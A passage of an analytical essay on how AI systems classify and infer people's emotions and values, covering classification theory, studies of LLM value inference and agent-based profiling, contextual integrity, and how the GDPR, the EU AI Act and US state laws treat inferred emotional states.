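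The free-text description is the most informative and the most likely to persuade her or her friend. But "beginning to find comfort" implies that she is recovering and that this is how grief ought to go, neither of which she said. Kim's *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* discusses what happens when AI systems reflect a user's meaning back and the user accepts the result. In the data Kim examined, the most common pattern was "quiet editorial replacement", in which the system tidied the user's meaning instead of exaggerating it. Tidying doesn't set off content filters, as exaggeration can.

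The likely responses in the table all treat her grief as something to reduce, but she may only want her friend to ask what else was in the coat.

### People who change to fit their categories

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied the consequences of such choices in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which covers classification systems including the International Classification of Diseases. They argued that every category gives weight to some points of view and silences others. In their view this is unavoidable and not always bad, but it is harder to question once a classification becomes infrastructure that people use without noticing. Their harshest example was apartheid South Africa, where an official's decision about a person's race determined where they could live and whom they could marry, and could divide a family.

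They also examined a classification of nursing work. Its developers wanted hospitals to recognise tasks that had been missing from records, but listing those tasks also made nurses easier to monitor. Classifying emotions presents the same dilemma. An assistant can't respond properly to grief if its schema has no category for it, but a schema that includes grief lets an advertiser search for the recently bereaved.

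A provisional list of emotions in a research prototype can last a long time if other software comes to depend on it. For example, if a notification filter, a calendar and a wellbeing app all read the entry "has valence, negative", a designer who wants to replace the two valences with something subtler will have to change all three.

Classifying people may also change them. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Kinds of People* (2006) that kinds of people are "moving targets", though we tend to regard them as definite classes with definite properties. Investigating people affects them, so they are no longer quite the people the investigators set out to describe. He called this the looping effect. Hacking (2007) adds that the changes in people then alter the classification, and lists the multiple personality cases of the 1980s among his studies. In "Making Up People", he reports that early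 patients had two or three personalities, and that within a decade the average was 17.

A looping effect could make an emotion-reading system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a chatbot wrongly infers that a man is anxious and keeps mentioning his anxiety. He starts to describe ordinary nerves before a meeting as "my anxiety", and later ticks "anxious" on a questionnaire. A researcher who compared the chatbot's inference with his questionnaire would count it as correct, even though the chatbot had influenced his answer. To detect this, researchers would need reports he made before seeing any inferences, or a comparison group that never saw them.

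Only half of Hacking's loop can operate with a fixed schema. Psychiatrists revised their categories as their patients changed, but six emotions in a database stay the same until a developer edits them, so until then only the users can adjust.

Stark and Hoey (2019), in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, make a similar argument about emotion AI. The available data reflect people's feelings only partially, but models built on these data are credited with "a descriptive power that is also a prescriptive power", because people may adjust their attitudes to match a supposedly objective measure. Stark and Hoey also worry that, since emotions play a part in how people decide what is right, technology that reshapes emotional expression could move those decisions towards the values of technology firms.

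These arguments are not experimental results, and there is little direct evidence for them. One small example comes from Quan and colleagues' study, in which a participant softened her wording so that a chatbot would stop exaggerating her distress. She was a volunteer with nothing to lose, and an employee whose manager saw a cheerfulness score would have a stronger reason to adjust their wording.

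Hoey has also worked on a system in which the prescriptive part is explicit. BayesACT builds on affect control theory, a sociological theory in which people in a given culture rate identities and actions on three scales: how good, how powerful and how active they are. An event that clashes with these ratings, such as a nurse insulting a patient, produces "deflection":

deflection = sum over the three scales of (cultural rating − impression left by the event)²

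The theory holds that people try to keep deflection low. Royer describes how BayesACT uses this idea to predict which emotions are appropriate in a situation and to guide users towards socially normative behaviour, for instance in assistive technology for people with dementia. People can object to that aim, but they can also ask whose ratings the system uses and replace them with another population's. It is much harder to find out whose judgements a list of six emotions reflects when the list has no stated source.

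### Nineteen values and twenty people

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) let people inspect how a language model had described them using a fixed schema of values. Twenty participants in their twenties, from varied cultural backgrounds, spent several weeks chatting with "Day", a friendly chatbot powered by Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. They also completed a 57-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values, such as tradition, humility and personal security, on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model then answered the same questions on their behalf, using only the chats, and the participants reviewed its answers and reasons in an interview.

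The model's answers matched the participants' exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two people choosing at random on a six-point scale would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The model had therefore learned something about the participants, though real answers cluster, which would make chance matches more common than random choice implies. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire.

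Several of the errors arose because the model had to answer every item. One man rated the security and stability of his country at 5, but the model, answering as him, gave it 2 and wrote that it was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in a month of casual conversation. A schema that allowed "no evidence" would have avoided the mistake. The model also had to estimate how much another participant valued wealth, and it cited as evidence a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch.

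Other errors came from the schema's categories. Schwartz's value of "face" concerns protecting one's public image, and one of its items measures how important it is to a person never to be shamed. A woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model gave her the maximum score of 6 for this item, with a stated confidence of 95%. She rated herself 3, because she doesn't much care what others think of her. Another participant explained that the shame he had described was self-inflicted and had little to do with public humiliation. The schema has a category for concern with public image but none for private shame, so the model recorded private shame as concern with image.

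Sometimes the model made finer distinctions than the questionnaire. The questionnaire's three items on wealth cover being rich, the power that money brings and showing off expensive possessions. People tended to answer them consistently (a reliability of .60, where 1 is perfect), while the model treated them as separate desires and its answers had a reliability of −.12. This counts as a failure by the questionnaire's standard because Schwartz chose to add the three answers together, although someone can want savings and find designer watches ridiculous without being inconsistent.

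Yun and colleagues chose this schema partly because Schwartz claims it applies across cultures, but participants still interpreted its wording through their own politics and customs. A Korean participant wondered whether wanting a "secure and stable" society would make her sound like a Republican. Another attributed her moderate answers to a Korean habit of choosing the middle of a scale, and preferred the model's more opinionated version of her.

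The researchers also warn that such a profile can present a temporary state as a permanent trait. One participant chatted with Day during exams and another while socially anxious. A value profile built from those chats could still affect how a chatbot treats them long after the exams or the anxiety had passed.

### Who has the last word

The man who valued national security agreed with the model after reading its explanation. "Wait, this one is really true," he said, "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or the fluent explanation may have talked him out of an opinion he held. The study doesn't show which happened, because he would end up agreeing with the model either way. For the same reason, the fact that 13 participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values is evidence of how persuasive the demonstration was, but only weak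 evidence that they were right.

Philosophers use the term first-person authority for the special standing of people's own statements about their minds, but this can't mean that people are always right. The same participant said that he had been "self-counseling" about his choice to do a PhD, and that his wish to be rich had shown up in his chats anyway. Others found that they had misread questions that the model had interpreted correctly. Memory also fails. A person asked in June about a bad week in March may mostly remember how it ended.

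Inoshita draws on the philosopher Richard Moran for a different account of this authority. On Moran's view, someone who says what she feels is taking responsibility for an attitude, not reporting an observation of an inner object. A man who tells his brother "I'm not angry with you any more" is partly committing himself to behave accordingly, and his brother can hold him to it. A classifier's output of "angry, 80%" isn't a commitment, so it can't replace this part of what he said even if the prediction is good.

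Inoshita then tries to justify the person's authority by appealing to the limits of measurement. Suppose five annotators read a message, and two label it "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". Inoshita treats the message's meaning as the distribution of labels that an unlimited number of such annotators would give under fixed instructions. Part of the uncertainty comes from asking only five people, but if the whole population is divided, asking more will only confirm the division. With more than 20 labels to choose from, five responses also provide very little information about the full distribution. So a model that confidently answers "confused" has not recovered the message's meaning in this sense.

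The argument then depends on a premise about what people ought to do. Inoshita states it openly, saying that nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative answer about something the system can't recover in principle. Such a system is like a scale marked in grams, which can't measure a difference of less than a gram. On this view, the person who had the feeling has the final say, because she knows its context and a wrong label from outside could distort how she understands herself.

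The measurement half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty that never shrinks to zero can still be measured. Each roll of a fair die is unpredictable, but rolling it often enough reveals its probabilities. One of Inoshita's measures of disagreement, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators pick different labels. In a sample of n people, it averages (1 − 1/n) times its true value, which is 20% too low for five people. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias and turns the .64 from the five votes above into .80. That estimate is still very imprecise, but a few hundred annotators would give a good one.

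Another problem is whose labels make up the distribution. If someone writes a cheerful post about a holiday that made her miserable, and every stranger who reads it labels it "joy", their disagreement is zero. Inoshita accepts that a system may have some limited authority where disagreement is negligible. But the writer has the better claim to say how she felt because she was there, whether or not the strangers agree with one another. Inoshita's points about context and harm support her authority even without the statistics. Kim's earlier account of the same principle, which both writers call "affective sovereignty", rests on autonomy and dignity, which seem to be a stronger basis for it.

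A person's account of what she felt and what it meant to her should stand unless there is a good reason against it, and she should be able to answer that reason. She can answer a friend who says "I think you're jealous", but not a system that stores "jealous" and changes its behaviour without telling her. She still can't overrule a log showing that she was awake at 3 am, and a doctor may still have good reason to worry if she denies being suicidal.

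Overriding someone's account can wrong them even when the account is mistaken. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes the wrong of giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice, which harms her as someone capable of knowing things. A system that discounts everyone's self-reports equally isn't quite a case of this, but it would come close if it discounted them more for people with a psychiatric diagnosis. A record could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping both what the woman said and what the system inferred, and marking which is which.

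### Does "normative" say anything?

A sceptic could find this trivial, because every description leaves things out. The grieving woman's own message left out most of her day. A bus timetable lists departure times and omits the view from the window, because someone decided that passengers care more about the times. If that kind of choice makes a schema normative, the timetable is normative too, and we learn nothing about describing people by calling a schema normative.

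The sceptic is right that selection alone is no objection to a schema, and it doesn't make a description false either. Inoshita points out that many scientific quantities depend on measurement conventions and are still real. The same goes for a schema. Once a designer has defined "stressed", whether someone meets the definition is a factual question.

Selections differ, however, in who makes them, who can contest them and what depends on them. Suppose a woman writes "low" in her diary, and an app records "has valence, negative" and holds back her messages until the evening. The two entries describe her mood in nearly the same way. She chose the word in her diary, she can cross it out, and nothing happens as a result. But a stranger chose the app's wording, she may not know the app's entry exists, and she could miss an invitation because of it. Both selections are normative, but saying so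 is helpful only if we also ask about these differences.

Shin and colleagues' proposals only partly meet that standard. A panel from several disciplines could catch a missing emotion or a naive theory, but its psychologists and philosophers would still be discussing other people. Shin and colleagues also ask for user control, which would let a woman stop her assistant from reacting to "stressed" but wouldn't give her a way to be described as anything that isn't on the list.

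### Who writes the schema

Free text can say that someone is laughing and crying, quote her own words and admit doubt. It still involves value judgements, but they are in the model's training and the prompt, where they are harder to inspect. A reviewer can read through a fixed schema's categories and notice a bad one, or notice that *tampo* is missing. One of Yun's participants observed that when Day's conversations gave no evidence about a subject, the system defaulted to ranking technology and mathematics above everything else. Reviewers can find defaults like this only by collecting many outputs and looking for patterns.

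A plural schema would describe the same moment in several ways. The wardrobe message could have the label "sadness", two scores and a descriptive sentence, and a large disagreement between them would be a useful warning. Inoshita similarly recommends that, in ambiguous cases, a system show a distribution of labels or leave the interpretation to the user. A plural schema makes it less likely that one theory of emotion goes unquestioned, but it doesn't settle which description the software acts on, and it multiplies the number of inferences a company holds about one person.

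*A Computational Framework to Identify Self-Aspects in Text* (Caporusso, Purver and Pollak, 2025) sets out an unusually careful plan for an ontology of how people experience themselves. The ontology divides the self into aspects, such as the bodily self and the narrative self. It divides these into elements, such as the sense of owning one's body, and the elements into modes, such as weak or strong. The researchers want categories that are useful in practice and detectable in text, so they draw on the literature, on texts and on meetings with mental health professionals and others who might use the finished models.

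Both criteria are reasonable, and both are value judgements. Something important to a person but rarely put into words would fail the second. The plan also has perhaps three annotators, possibly the same researchers who write the ontology, and it suggests majority voting for most disagreements, with the first author settling complex cases. This should produce consistent labels, but people who wrote the definitions are likely to agree about them, so their agreement wouldn't show that the categories fit anyone else. A majority vote also discards the minority's reading, which may be the one the speaker would have recognised, and the plan has no step in which speakers look at the labels. Caporusso and colleagues themselves warn that the ontology could privilege some conceptions of the self over others, and that people in different cultures may express the self differently.

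People can also take part after a system is built, by finding its mistakes. Howell (2024) draws on encounters with emotion AI that was repeatedly wrong to suggest how design can help ordinary users audit these systems informally. However, users will notice an absurd label more readily than a missing one, so auditing works better for correcting a schema's existing labels than for adding new ones.

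The most radical option is to let people write their own schemas. The grieving woman might want two categories, "Mum days" and "other days", which a psychologist would be unlikely to propose. Yun and colleagues' study offers a little indirect evidence that a person's own questions capture something standard ones miss. Each participant wrote three questions they would use to vet a potential friend, such as how to reconcile with someone you have wronged. A language model answered these and two standard questions, about wealth and community, once in the participant's voice and once as their opposite. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer sounded like them.

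| Questions | Answer in the participant's voice | Answer as their opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 4.80 | 2.85 | 1.95 |
| Community or individual freedom | 4.95 | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| The participant's own questions | 4.83 | 2.27 | 2.56 |

The two voices were easier to tell apart on the questions people had written themselves. Twenty people is a small sample, and some of their questions were about hobbies, where an opposite is easy to spot. Still, the result is what one would expect if people ask about what distinguishes them.

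A private schema takes effort to write, and people may choose categories that flatter them. Nobody can compare "Mum days" across a thousand users, so the only way to measure how accurately a model detects them is to ask each user. A clinician who needs to know whether a patient is getting worse will want a standard questionnaire, with categories that someone else chose and tested. An assistant that only has to decide whether to mention the wardrobe doesn't need one and could use her words.

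## Privacy theory and law on inferred states

People can't dispute what a system has concluded about their feelings if they never learn of the conclusion. Stronger privacy protection may not prevent such conclusions, because engineers and legislators designed most protections for information that people disclose, not for states that a system infers.

### Why protecting data does not prevent inference

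Removing names is the most familiar privacy protection, but it works badly against a reader who can reason about what is left. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who posts a screenshot of an email accepting their first conference paper, with the identifying details masked. Another of their posts praises the food near campus, and the platform displays their city, which has only one university. The conference publishes its accepted papers with authors and affiliations. An agent (a language model that can run searches and act on the results) could combine these facts to identify the researcher.

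An assistant can infer that a user is miserable and change how it treats them even if it identifies them only by an account number, not a name.

Encryption keeps messages from outsiders, but a chatbot has to read a message to answer it. The woman who asked for help with her sick-leave note gave the note to the chatbot herself, so encrypting the stored copy would not have prevented the inference about work pressure.

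Researchers have also worked hard to stop models from memorising their training data. Du and colleagues explain that attackers can sometimes find out whether a document was in the training data, or extract passages from it. One defence is differential privacy, which limits how much a single person's record can affect the result of training:

P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record)

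A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including her record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. This guarantee covers only her record in the training data. A model can still learn from other people's records that those who offer to work through a fever often feel under pressure, and apply this to her note, even if it has never processed anything else she wrote.

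### What automated profiling costs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much an agent could find out about 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, with people checking every fact. Starting with each person's name and main affiliation, the agent searched the web, picked out promising results, and added, updated or deleted facts in a profile. It then used the gaps in the profile to plan further searches.

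| Who compiled the profile | Facts per person | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The paper's summary gives an accuracy of over 90% within 10 minutes, for less than $3. Only the GPT-4o agent was that accurate within the time limit, and it refused 30% of the requests. At 93% accuracy, a profile of 96 facts would contain about seven false ones, and nothing would distinguish them from the true ones. The researchers chose academics because so much reliable information about them is public, so the agent would probably find less about most other people. The test is also weak evidence about inferring feelings, which are much harder to check than someone's employer.

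In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) profiled 891 Australians from about 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown them, a trace that people don't write themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the advertisements, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile. The researchers estimate that using language models was 223 times cheaper and 52 times faster than having people do the work.

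The profiles were less impressive than the savings. The model identified employment status with 62% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing full-time work, and its 9% accuracy for income bracket was no better than guessing. It identified gender with 76% accuracy, about 12 percentage points better than the 64% from always guessing the more common gender among these volunteers. Comparing the model with a guess based on the Australian census would overstate that gain, because the gender that is more common in the census made up only 36% of the volunteers.

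Even so, the fall in cost weakens a protection that people have relied on without noticing, which is the time it takes to investigate someone. Investigating 500 employees by hand, at 18 minutes each, would take 150 hours, and few managers would spend that long out of curiosity. Automated investigations at $3 each would cost $1,500 in total.

It is less clear whether searching public information violates privacy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated conclusions drawn from several sources as more invasive than single facts. But they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information was an invasion at all. A simple division between public and private information can't explain both findings.

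### Contextual integrity and a work email

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity partly to deal with such cases. Her theory describes a flow of information using five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes from sender to recipient. A doctor can properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer would usually break the norms of medicine.

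Suppose an employee emails a colleague, "Fine, I'll redo the slides tonight." Her company's software scores the email as resentful and shows the score to her manager.

| Parameter | The email | The mood score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The employee |
| Sender | The employee | The company's software |
| Recipient | Her colleague | Her manager |
| Type of information | A promise about work | A claim about her feelings |
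| Transmission principle | She chose to send it | The software sends it automatically |

When a company turns an employee's email into a mood score, only the person the information is about stays the same, so rules about who may open the email would miss most of what has changed. Nissenbaum would treat the score as a provisional violation if it broke the workplace's established norms. She would then weigh the interests at stake and ask whether the new flow of information served the workplace's purposes. The company could argue that the score helps managers notice overwork, and the employee could reply that a manager can ask her about her workload.

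Roemmich (2025), in *Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI*, reports how comfortable Americans are with employers and healthcare providers inferring their emotions. Participants rated their comfort for 14 purposes on a scale from 0 to 100. One sample of 300 people matched the US population by race, sex and age, and another of 385 consisted of people from racial or gender minorities or with experience of mental illness. In both samples, average comfort was about 32.5 for employers and 50 for healthcare providers.

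Comfort also depended on the purpose of the inference. Respondents were 6 to 7 points more comfortable with predicting whether someone might harm others than with general insights into employees' wellbeing, and about 3.5 points less comfortable with inferring an individual's mental health. Using speech or text instead of facial images raised comfort with employers by only 2.7 points in the national sample and 4.3 in the other. These results suggest that people care more about who infers their feelings than about which of these records they use. But the survey combined speech and text into one category, so it didn't measure how people feel about email alone.

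People can get used to surveillance, so their comfort with it is an imperfect guide to whether it is proper. Prégent makes a related criticism of contextual integrity. She imagines Marie, a surgeon going through a custody dispute, whose hospital monitors emotions to check that staff are fit to operate. Her colleagues see a screen that says she is "Not emotionally ready to proceed". Once such monitoring is an official protocol, it matches the hospital's norms, and it serves patient safety, one of the hospital's purposes, so it might be acceptable under the theory.

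Roemmich responds by adding purpose as a sixth parameter and requiring every flow to respect a minimum standard of human dignity, whatever the local norms. She applies this to Crisis Text Line, a support service that used data from people in crisis commercially to help fund its work. The organisation had approved this internally, but Roemmich argues that it betrayed the confidence of people who had written for help. Applying the dignity standard gives a clearer answer than applying local norms, but people will still disagree about what dignity requires in Marie's case, where a patient's life may also be at risk.

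### Whether emotional privacy is a separate right

Roemmich interviewed workers about monitoring and argues that emotional privacy deserves its own protection. One worker was a high school teacher whose employer expected her to stay positive when teenagers insulted her. She believed that getting visibly angry would lead to an investigation, and felt that she could not even have negative feelings at work. What was wrong here would be hard to explain using a theory concerned only with access to data, because nobody had leaked a secret about her.

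Prégent defines the right more precisely: a system violates it when it defeats a person's ability to manage how easily others can read her emotions. The right doesn't entitle people to always hide their feelings, since everyone sometimes blushes or lets a sigh escape. Marie's calm manner helps her do her job and keep her divorce out of it. Once the monitor's reading contradicts that manner, her colleagues see her calm as inauthentic, and she can do little to change their minds.

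The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has challenged similar arguments about security cameras. He asks why it violates privacy for a camera to watch the street if a neighbour may watch it from a window. The same question applies here, because colleagues guess one another's moods from emails every day. Prégent replies that human guesses are tentative and open to correction, whereas machine readings can be continuous and one-sided. Small improvements in a technology can eventually create a different practice, as happened when mobile phones became pocket computers.

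This reply has two weaknesses. Prégent assumes that a "fully functional" system is already a different practice, which Ryberg would dispute. She also imagines a system that is never wrong, while the language models tested on people's own accounts of their feelings are often wrong. A reply based on power doesn't need either assumption. Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold answered Ryberg by pointing to the state's coercive power and its capacity to keep records. A company can likewise store a year of mood scores and consult them before a pay review, unlike a colleague who notices a curt email. Ryberg maintains that such arguments don't identify a wrong to privacy in particular. But whether anyone can stop the wrong may matter more to an employee than whether it is one of privacy or of power.

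There is also a practical case against creating a separate right. Emotions overlap with health, beliefs and private life, which other rights already protect. Roemmich concludes that a new right could make enforcement more consistent but isn't strictly necessary if existing rights are applied with her standard of dignity. A new category would also need a boundary, which companies could exploit. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the European Commission's guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state instead of an emotion, so a supplier could be tempted to relabel "demoralised" as "low energy".

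These objections are stronger arguments against adding another right than against the interest Roemmich and Prégent describe. Whether that interest needs its own law depends on how well existing law covers inferred feelings.

### Whether a false inference can violate privacy

On one theory that Prégent discusses, privacy is violated only if someone gains actual access to personal information. If software concludes that a woman who asked for sick leave is depressed, when she only has flu, her employer has learned nothing true about her mental health. On this view, she may have suffered an injustice, but not a loss of privacy.

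However, the software analysed her messages, which was equally intrusive whether its conclusion was right or wrong. If only correct conclusions counted as intrusions, a company could defend analysing everyone's messages by showing that its software was inaccurate. She may also have to correct the mistake by revealing something she had wanted to keep private, such as a diagnosis or a pregnancy.

Prégent argues that the alert harms Marie even if her colleagues never learn what she actually feels, because it takes away her control over how they see her. More accurate software wouldn't solve this, and Roemmich points out that accurate surveillance can be more invasive. The complaint is much stronger against a company that infers her feelings from messages written for another purpose and reports them to someone with power over her than against a friend, whose wrong guess isn't a violation.

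### Inferences under the GDPR

Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The information doesn't have to come from that person or be true. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his examination script, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were his personal data because they expressed an opinion about his performance. Similarly, a mood score linked to an employee is personal data because it is an assessment of that employee.

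The employee therefore has a right to see the score, but contesting it is harder. In an earlier case, *YS* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. *Nowak* took a broader view of opinions but didn't give candidates a right to correct their wrong answers. Someone can ask a company to correct an inaccurate inference, but it would be difficult to prove that she wasn't resentful on a particular day.

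An employer that replaces names with codes must still follow these rules if it keeps the list matching codes to names. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people concerned but not for a recipient that can't.

Article 9 gives stronger protection to certain types of data, including data about health, and Article 4 says that health includes mental health. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. Three judgments extend this protection to inferences:

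- In a Lithuanian case from 2022, an official had to publish his partner's name. The Court held that this was sensitive data because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it.
- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying them for someone else.

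A record that an employee is "probably depressed" is therefore likely to be health data even if it is wrong, while a record that they were "annoyed by the meeting" almost certainly isn't. "Stressed" is harder to classify, and the Court has not ruled on it. One stressful afternoon is weak evidence of anyone's health, but a company that tracks stress for months to find people with burnout is looking for a health problem.

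The judgments do not settle whether data count as health data whenever someone could deduce a health condition from them, or only once a company has done so. Under the first reading, almost any long chat history might qualify, because a language model can find weak evidence of depression in ordinary messages. Article 9 would then cover most correspondence, and companies would need an exception to run an email service. Under the second, people would get the stronger protection only after a company had made the inference they wanted to prevent.

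### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that EU law gives people too little control over what companies conclude about them. They called inferences "economy class" personal data, because people's rights over them are weaker in practice than their rights over data they have provided. Their proposal concerns inferences that could invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify. Before using one, a company would have to explain why:

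1. the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose or decision; and
3. the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. For a mood score, the company would have to justify using messages between colleagues, explain what resentment has to do with a pay review, and show how often the score matches what employees say they feel. The last requirement could stop many current products, but only if regulators specified how to measure the match. Otherwise, a supplier could quote a high accuracy figure for a system that can't distinguish one employee's mood from another's. Even a reliable method will be wrong about some people, so they would still need the right to challenge individual results. A strict reliability test could also encourage companies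 to collect more personal data to pass it.

The EU has not adopted this right. The GDPR comes closest in its rules on decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. These rules would cover a mood score that led automatically to dismissal, but probably not one that made a manager slightly colder towards someone.

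The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position on a package of amendments (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The Council will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and the present text applies until the two agree.

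*Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026, netzpolitik.org) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work.

### Emotion recognition in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm CMS explains that a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but that using voice recognition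 to track its customers' emotions falls outside the ban.

Whether the ban covers written text depends on whether the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system applies to it. Article 3 defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Such data can come from tone of voice but not from the meaning of a sentence. The ban itself, in Article 5(1)(f), doesn't use the defined term or mention biometric data. It refers only to systems that infer emotions, so on its own it would seem to cover software that scores employees' messages. The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading, because it explains the ban by describing the problems of systems that use biometric data.

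The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) adopt the narrower interpretation. For example, they exclude from the ban software that infers emotions from written text to define the style or tone of an article, because it doesn't use biometric data. The same reason applies to monitoring an employee's writing, which is much more intrusive. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could still decide that the ban covers text, although the preamble makes that unlikely.

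According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines on the ban include systems that infer emotions from keystrokes. A company therefore may not infer that an employee is angry from the rhythm of her typing, but on the Commission's interpretation the ban doesn't stop it from inferring this from what she typed.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, 2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss lists recruitment and emotion recognition among these systems. The amendment added two prohibited practices and kept those already in force, according to the information site euaiact.com's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the workplace ban still applies.

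The amendment also didn't delay the duty to notify people about emotion recognition, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to the National Law Review. But the Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, so a company that infers moods only from text doesn't have to give this notice.

### Inferred states in American law

Roemmich notes that US federal law sets no general limit on worker surveillance, although government employees have some constitutional protection. Individual US states set the main rules on inferences about people's emotions and psychology.

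The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to profile someone's characteristics, such as their psychological trends, attitudes or behaviour. In 2022, the state's attorney general issued an opinion that people can ask to see the inferences a business has generated about them, even those drawn from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets about how it produced them. People can also ask it to correct inaccurate information. It is less certain that they can have inferences deleted, because the right to deletion covers information that a business collected "from" the consumer, and the business produces inferences itself.

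California gives extra protection to sensitive information, including information about health. In 2024 it added neural data to this category, defined as measurements of a person's nervous system activity and excluding anything inferred from other kinds of data. An estimate of someone's stress therefore counts as neural data if a headband measures it from brain signals, but not if software infers it from their emails.

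Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) deals with inference more directly. Its definition of health data includes information that an algorithm derives from data unrelated to health, so a mental health condition inferred from shopping records can qualify. But the law doesn't protect people acting as employees.

Several states have also passed laws about chatbots that offer companionship or mental health support:

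| State and year of enactment | Main rule about users' mental states |
|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | AI companions must have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| California, 2025 | Companion chatbots must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Illinois, 2025 | Licensed therapists may not let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states |
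| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots may not sell users' identifiable health information or messages, with limited exceptions |

Unlike the AI Act, New York's law defines emotion recognition to include the analysis of text. It doesn't ban the practice, and it requires companies to look for signs that a user may be suicidal. California's law also depends on recognising such signs. A chatbot can't direct a suicidal user to a crisis line without first inferring from the messages that the person may need one. Illinois, by contrast, forbids therapists to delegate the detection of emotions to AI.

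These approaches don't necessarily conflict. A companion chatbot may be the only listener when someone describes wanting to die, whereas a therapist is there to judge the risk personally. A legislature that required chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts could still restrict what companies do with those inferences, because a warning sign that justifies showing someone a crisis line doesn't justify adding "suicidal" to their permanent profile.

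### An employer that scores its staff's moods

Suppose a company with customer service centres in Dublin and Sacramento scores employees' moods from their voices during calls. After its lawyers object, it instead scores the messages employees send one another on the company's chat system.

| Rule | Scoring voices | Scoring chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban at work | Applies, unless the system is for medical or safety reasons | Does not apply, on the Commission's interpretation |
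| AI Act duty to notify people | Applies to any permitted use | Does not apply |
| AI Act high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Apply to any permitted use | Apply if the system monitors or evaluates employees' performance or behaviour |
| GDPR | Applies | Applies |
| California's privacy law | Applies | Applies |

The Commission's guidelines interpret the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, and they don't accept general monitoring for stress or burnout as a safety measure. The company in Dublin therefore could not qualify for an exception simply by saying that the voice system was meant to protect employees' wellbeing.

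The ban does not apply if the company analyses chat messages instead, although it may learn just as much about its staff. The GDPR still requires a legal basis for the scoring. Consent is unlikely to qualify, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The company would probably claim a legitimate interest, and would then have to show that the scoring was necessary and that employees' rights did not outweigh its interest. If the system labelled people as depressed, the company would also need an exception under Article 9.

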